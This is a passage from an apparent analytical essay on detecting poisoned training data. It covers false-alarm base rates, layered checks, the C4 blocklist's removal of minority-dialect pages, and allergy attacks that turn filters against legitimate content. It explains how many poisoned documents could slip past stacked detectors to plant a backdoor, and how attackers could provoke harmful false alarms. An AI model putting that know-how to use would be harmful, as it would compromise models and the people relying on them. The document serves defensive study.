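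Improving the true-positive rate hardly helps. Even if the detector caught all 250 poisoned documents, its precision would still be only 0.25%. To make half the alarms real, the developer would have to reduce the false-positive rate to

225 / 100,000,000 = 0.000225%

or about one clean document in 444,000. Confusion training's rate of 0.1% on ImageNet, a good result for an image detector, is more than 400 times too high.

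Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. The same thing happens as training datasets grow, if attackers need a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, the same detector's precision falls to about 0.02%.

False alarms also affect the people who respond to them. Axelsson found no experiments on computer security staff, but studies of industrial plants suggested that operators would mostly stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. A reviewer who has just approved 400 harmless documents in a row may well approve a poisoned one.

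### Requiring a second signal

One way to reduce false alarms is to act only when a second signal confirms the first. A developer might run an anomaly detector, then check whether each flagged document has a suspicious effect on the model. A lymphocyte similarly needs both a match and confirmation from an activated cell.

Suppose the second signal confirms 80% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones. Then 180 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones remain, and the precision is

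180 / 1,180 ≈ 15%

A reviewer could check them all in about 20 hours.

Requiring both checks to flag a document lowers the true-positive rate to 72%. If the developer deletes only the flagged documents, 70 of the 250 poisoned ones stay in the training set. Souly and colleagues found that 100 were not enough to plant a backdoor reliably, so 70 might be too few to work. But an attacker who supplied 400 poisoned documents would get 112 past the same two checks. Adding a third check as good as the second would raise the precision to about 94%, but would leave 106 of the original 250 in place. So a developer who keeps adding checks to get rid of false alarms may let through enough poison to create a working backdoor.

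The calculation also assumes that the two signals make independent mistakes, meaning that a clean document the first detector flags is no more likely than any other clean document to set off the second. If the second signal's false-positive rate is 1% over the whole dataset, it flags about a million clean documents. All 100,000 of the first detector's false alarms could be among them. The next table shows how much this matters:

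| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second confirms | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1,000 | 15% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1.8% |
| 30% | 30,000 | 0.6% |
| 100% | 100,000 | 0.2% |

Some overlap is likely. A document in a rare dialect looks unusual and is also hard for the model to predict, so training on it may change the model more than training on an ordinary document does. If a developer combines confusion training or ASSET with an anomaly detector that uses the same trusted examples, a topic missing from those examples can set off both.

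True alarms may not be independent either. An attacker who makes poison look like clean data may weaken both signals at once. If so, the second will miss more than 20% of the poison that the first barely caught.

A developer can easily measure how often the two signals raise the same false alarms by running the second on 1,000 documents drawn at random from those the first flagged. At a precision of 0.2%, about 998 of them will be clean, so nobody has to read them to get a rough answer. If the signals are independent, the second should flag about ten. If it flags 300, it adds very little. Measuring the overlap on poisoned documents is harder, because the developer has to plant some, and a real attacker's may look different.

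A document's source might make a better second signal, since it doesn't depend on how the text looks or how the model responds to it. But it isn't fully independent, because people who write in a rare dialect may also publish on small, little-known websites.

### How a word filter removed minority dialects

The best-documented example of a filter removing legitimate minority text comes from C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models. Its creators tried to remove offensive pages by deleting any that contained a word from a blocklist. The list came from a search engine, which had used it to keep such words out of its suggested searches.

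Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. They used a statistical model of dialects to sort the pages by variety of English:

| Variety of English | Share of pages the blocklist removed | Share of the pages left in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
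| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The percentages are estimates, because the dialect model was trained on tweets and dialect is an imperfect guide to who wrote a page. But a few misclassified pages could not explain a gap between 6% and 42%.

Calculating from the table, we estimate that the blocklist removed about 6.3% of all pages, almost the same as the rate for White-aligned English. African American English made up less than 1% of the pages removed. Someone who checked only the overall rate, or read a hundred deleted pages, would probably not have noticed that the filter had removed nearly half of the pages in African American English.

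Much of the deleted text was not the kind the filter was meant to remove. In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual, while other groups dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be deleted. Dodge and colleagues read a small sample of these and judged 22% of the pages containing "lesbian" and 36% of those containing "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. They recommend against using blocklists to filter web text.

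C4's blocklist searched for fixed words and ignored how unusual a page was or what it did to a model, so it resembles a scanner for known triggers more than either family of detectors. Although it was not a poison detector, the cause of its errors is relevant to detectors in general. It relied on a feature that was easier to measure than the property its creators cared about, and that feature was more common in some people's legitimate writing than in others'. Rarity in a dataset is also such a feature, and it is by definition more common among minorities.

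The image experiments give some evidence that actual poison detectors make similar errors. RPP wrongly flagged many photos in the naturally imbalanced wildlife collection, though we can't tell from a single overall rate which species lost the most photos. SAGE raised far more false alarms when its reference examples were drawn at random, probably because 20 random examples can easily leave out one of the ten classes.

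### Is this like autoimmunity?

A filter that deletes good data seems comparable to autoimmune disease, and the antivirus case is the closest match. Microsoft's program blocked a printer file because it resembled a doctored copy. In rheumatic fever, the immune system attacks the body's own tissue because it resembles streptococcal bacteria. Both errors began with a correct response to something harmful.

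The comparison is weaker for ordinary false alarms. Wrongly removing a document from a huge dataset usually does less harm than damaging an organ, because most documents have many near-substitutes. Autoimmune inflammation can also sustain itself, but a filter that runs once cannot.

Something similar could happen if developers use filtered data to define what is normal. The figures for C4 imply that the blocklist reduced the share of pages in African American English from about 0.11% to 0.07%. An anomaly detector trained on C4 would learn that the dialect is rarer than it was on the web, and might flag more of it in the next dataset.

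An autoimmune disease eventually causes symptoms in the patient, but a developer whose filter removes a dialect may not notice the harm, because average test scores may hardly change. The harm also falls on other people, those whose writing the model later handles badly. Dodge and colleagues warn of this effect on technology such as machine translation.

### False alarms from harm signals

Looking for harm doesn't necessarily protect minorities, because it depends on how the developer adds up the harm. Suppose a website tests each new batch of training data on 1,000 comments, 980 in a common variety of English and 20 in a rare dialect. A batch of honest, correctly labelled comments in the dialect has this effect, with made-up numbers:

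| Checking comments | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Common variety (980) | 931 | 919 |
| Rare dialect (20) | 10 | 18 |
| All (1,000) | 941 | 937 |

Accuracy on the dialect rises from 50% to 90%, but the filter makes four more mistakes overall. A test like RONI could therefore reject the batch as harmful. To avoid this, the developer would have to know which groups to include and set a separate standard for each.

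Difficult examples can cause false alarms too. If a model is confidently wrong about a sarcastic comment, one step of training on that comment usually changes its parameters more than a step on an obvious insult would. A detector that measures only the size of the change may mistake the sarcastic comment for poison, and removing it would make the model worse at handling sarcasm.

Deleting an accidentally mislabelled example has a similar effect, but the loss is smaller because the model was learning something false from that example. Correcting the label would usually be better than deleting it, especially in a rare class. The bystander effect causes more false alarms when a detector measures harm batch by batch.

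### Allergy attacks

An attacker may want to cause false alarms. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) studied systems meant to stop new computer worms. Such a system monitors a network for suspicious traffic, automatically generates a pattern that identifies it, called a signature, and blocks whatever matches. In an allergy attack, someone manipulates the system into generating a signature that matches normal traffic. The system then blocks that traffic and cuts off the network.

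The term "allergy attack" fits because the blocked traffic is as harmless as pollen. Unlike pollen, however, an attacker provokes the reaction deliberately, and the attack works because the defence responds automatically.

Some researchers suggested checking each new signature against a stored collection of normal traffic and discarding any that matched. This is essentially Burnet's purge, or negative selection. In *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, Chung and Mok (2007) argue that this check doesn't solve the problem and describe two attacks it can't stop if normal traffic has certain common characteristics. A stored collection is a sample, so it can't include every legitimate request people will make in future.

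Spam filters are open to the same kind of manipulation. In an experiment reported in *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz (2017) poisoned a filter so that it easily suppressed genuine emails to voters from Helios, an online voting system. Bursztein describes similar real attacks, in which people abuse reporting tools to make a classifier treat legitimate content, such as a competitor's, as abusive. The doctored printer file had the same effect on customers who had nothing to do with the attack.

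An allergy attack could also work against a poison detector for training data. If a developer blocks everything that resembles known poison, an attacker could try to get a whole topic removed by supplying conspicuous poison about it. This wouldn't require a working backdoor, or even any poison in the final dataset.

The adaptive attacks on ASSET sometimes made it flag more than a third of the clean images. These attacks were designed to hide the poison rather than to cause false alarms, so they don't show how much damage a deliberate allergy attack could do.

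### When a false alarm is cheap

The detector in the 250-document example flags about 100,000 clean documents, or 0.1% of the dataset. The effect of deleting them depends partly on which documents they are. If they are spread evenly over every topic and language, deleting them will probably not make the model worse, and the developer can accept a precision of 0.2% without reading the flagged documents.

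Suppose instead that all 100,000 come from one language with only 200,000 documents in the dataset. The overall false-positive rate is the same, but the model loses half of its training documents in that language. In a small, specialised dataset, even one deletion can matter, such as the only photo of an employee with a bandaged face. Similarly, Chung and Mok proposed measuring the damage from an allergy attack on a network with a version of PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them, because blocking one important page can do more damage than blocking many obscure ones.

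The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the developer responds. Deleting a document takes little effort, and having someone read it takes more. Making a model unlearn flagged examples can do real damage if many of them are clean, as happened in a test of ASSET. Accusing a supplier of sabotage requires much higher precision than any of these, because the harm from a false accusation falls on one supplier instead of being spread over a hundred million documents.

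Before deleting anything permanently, a developer can compare removal rates across languages, topics and sources, and have people read a sample from each group that loses an unusually large share. Keeping the removed documents also lets others check the filter later. Dodge and colleagues could measure what C4's blocklist had removed only because they had a version of the dataset made without the blocklist.
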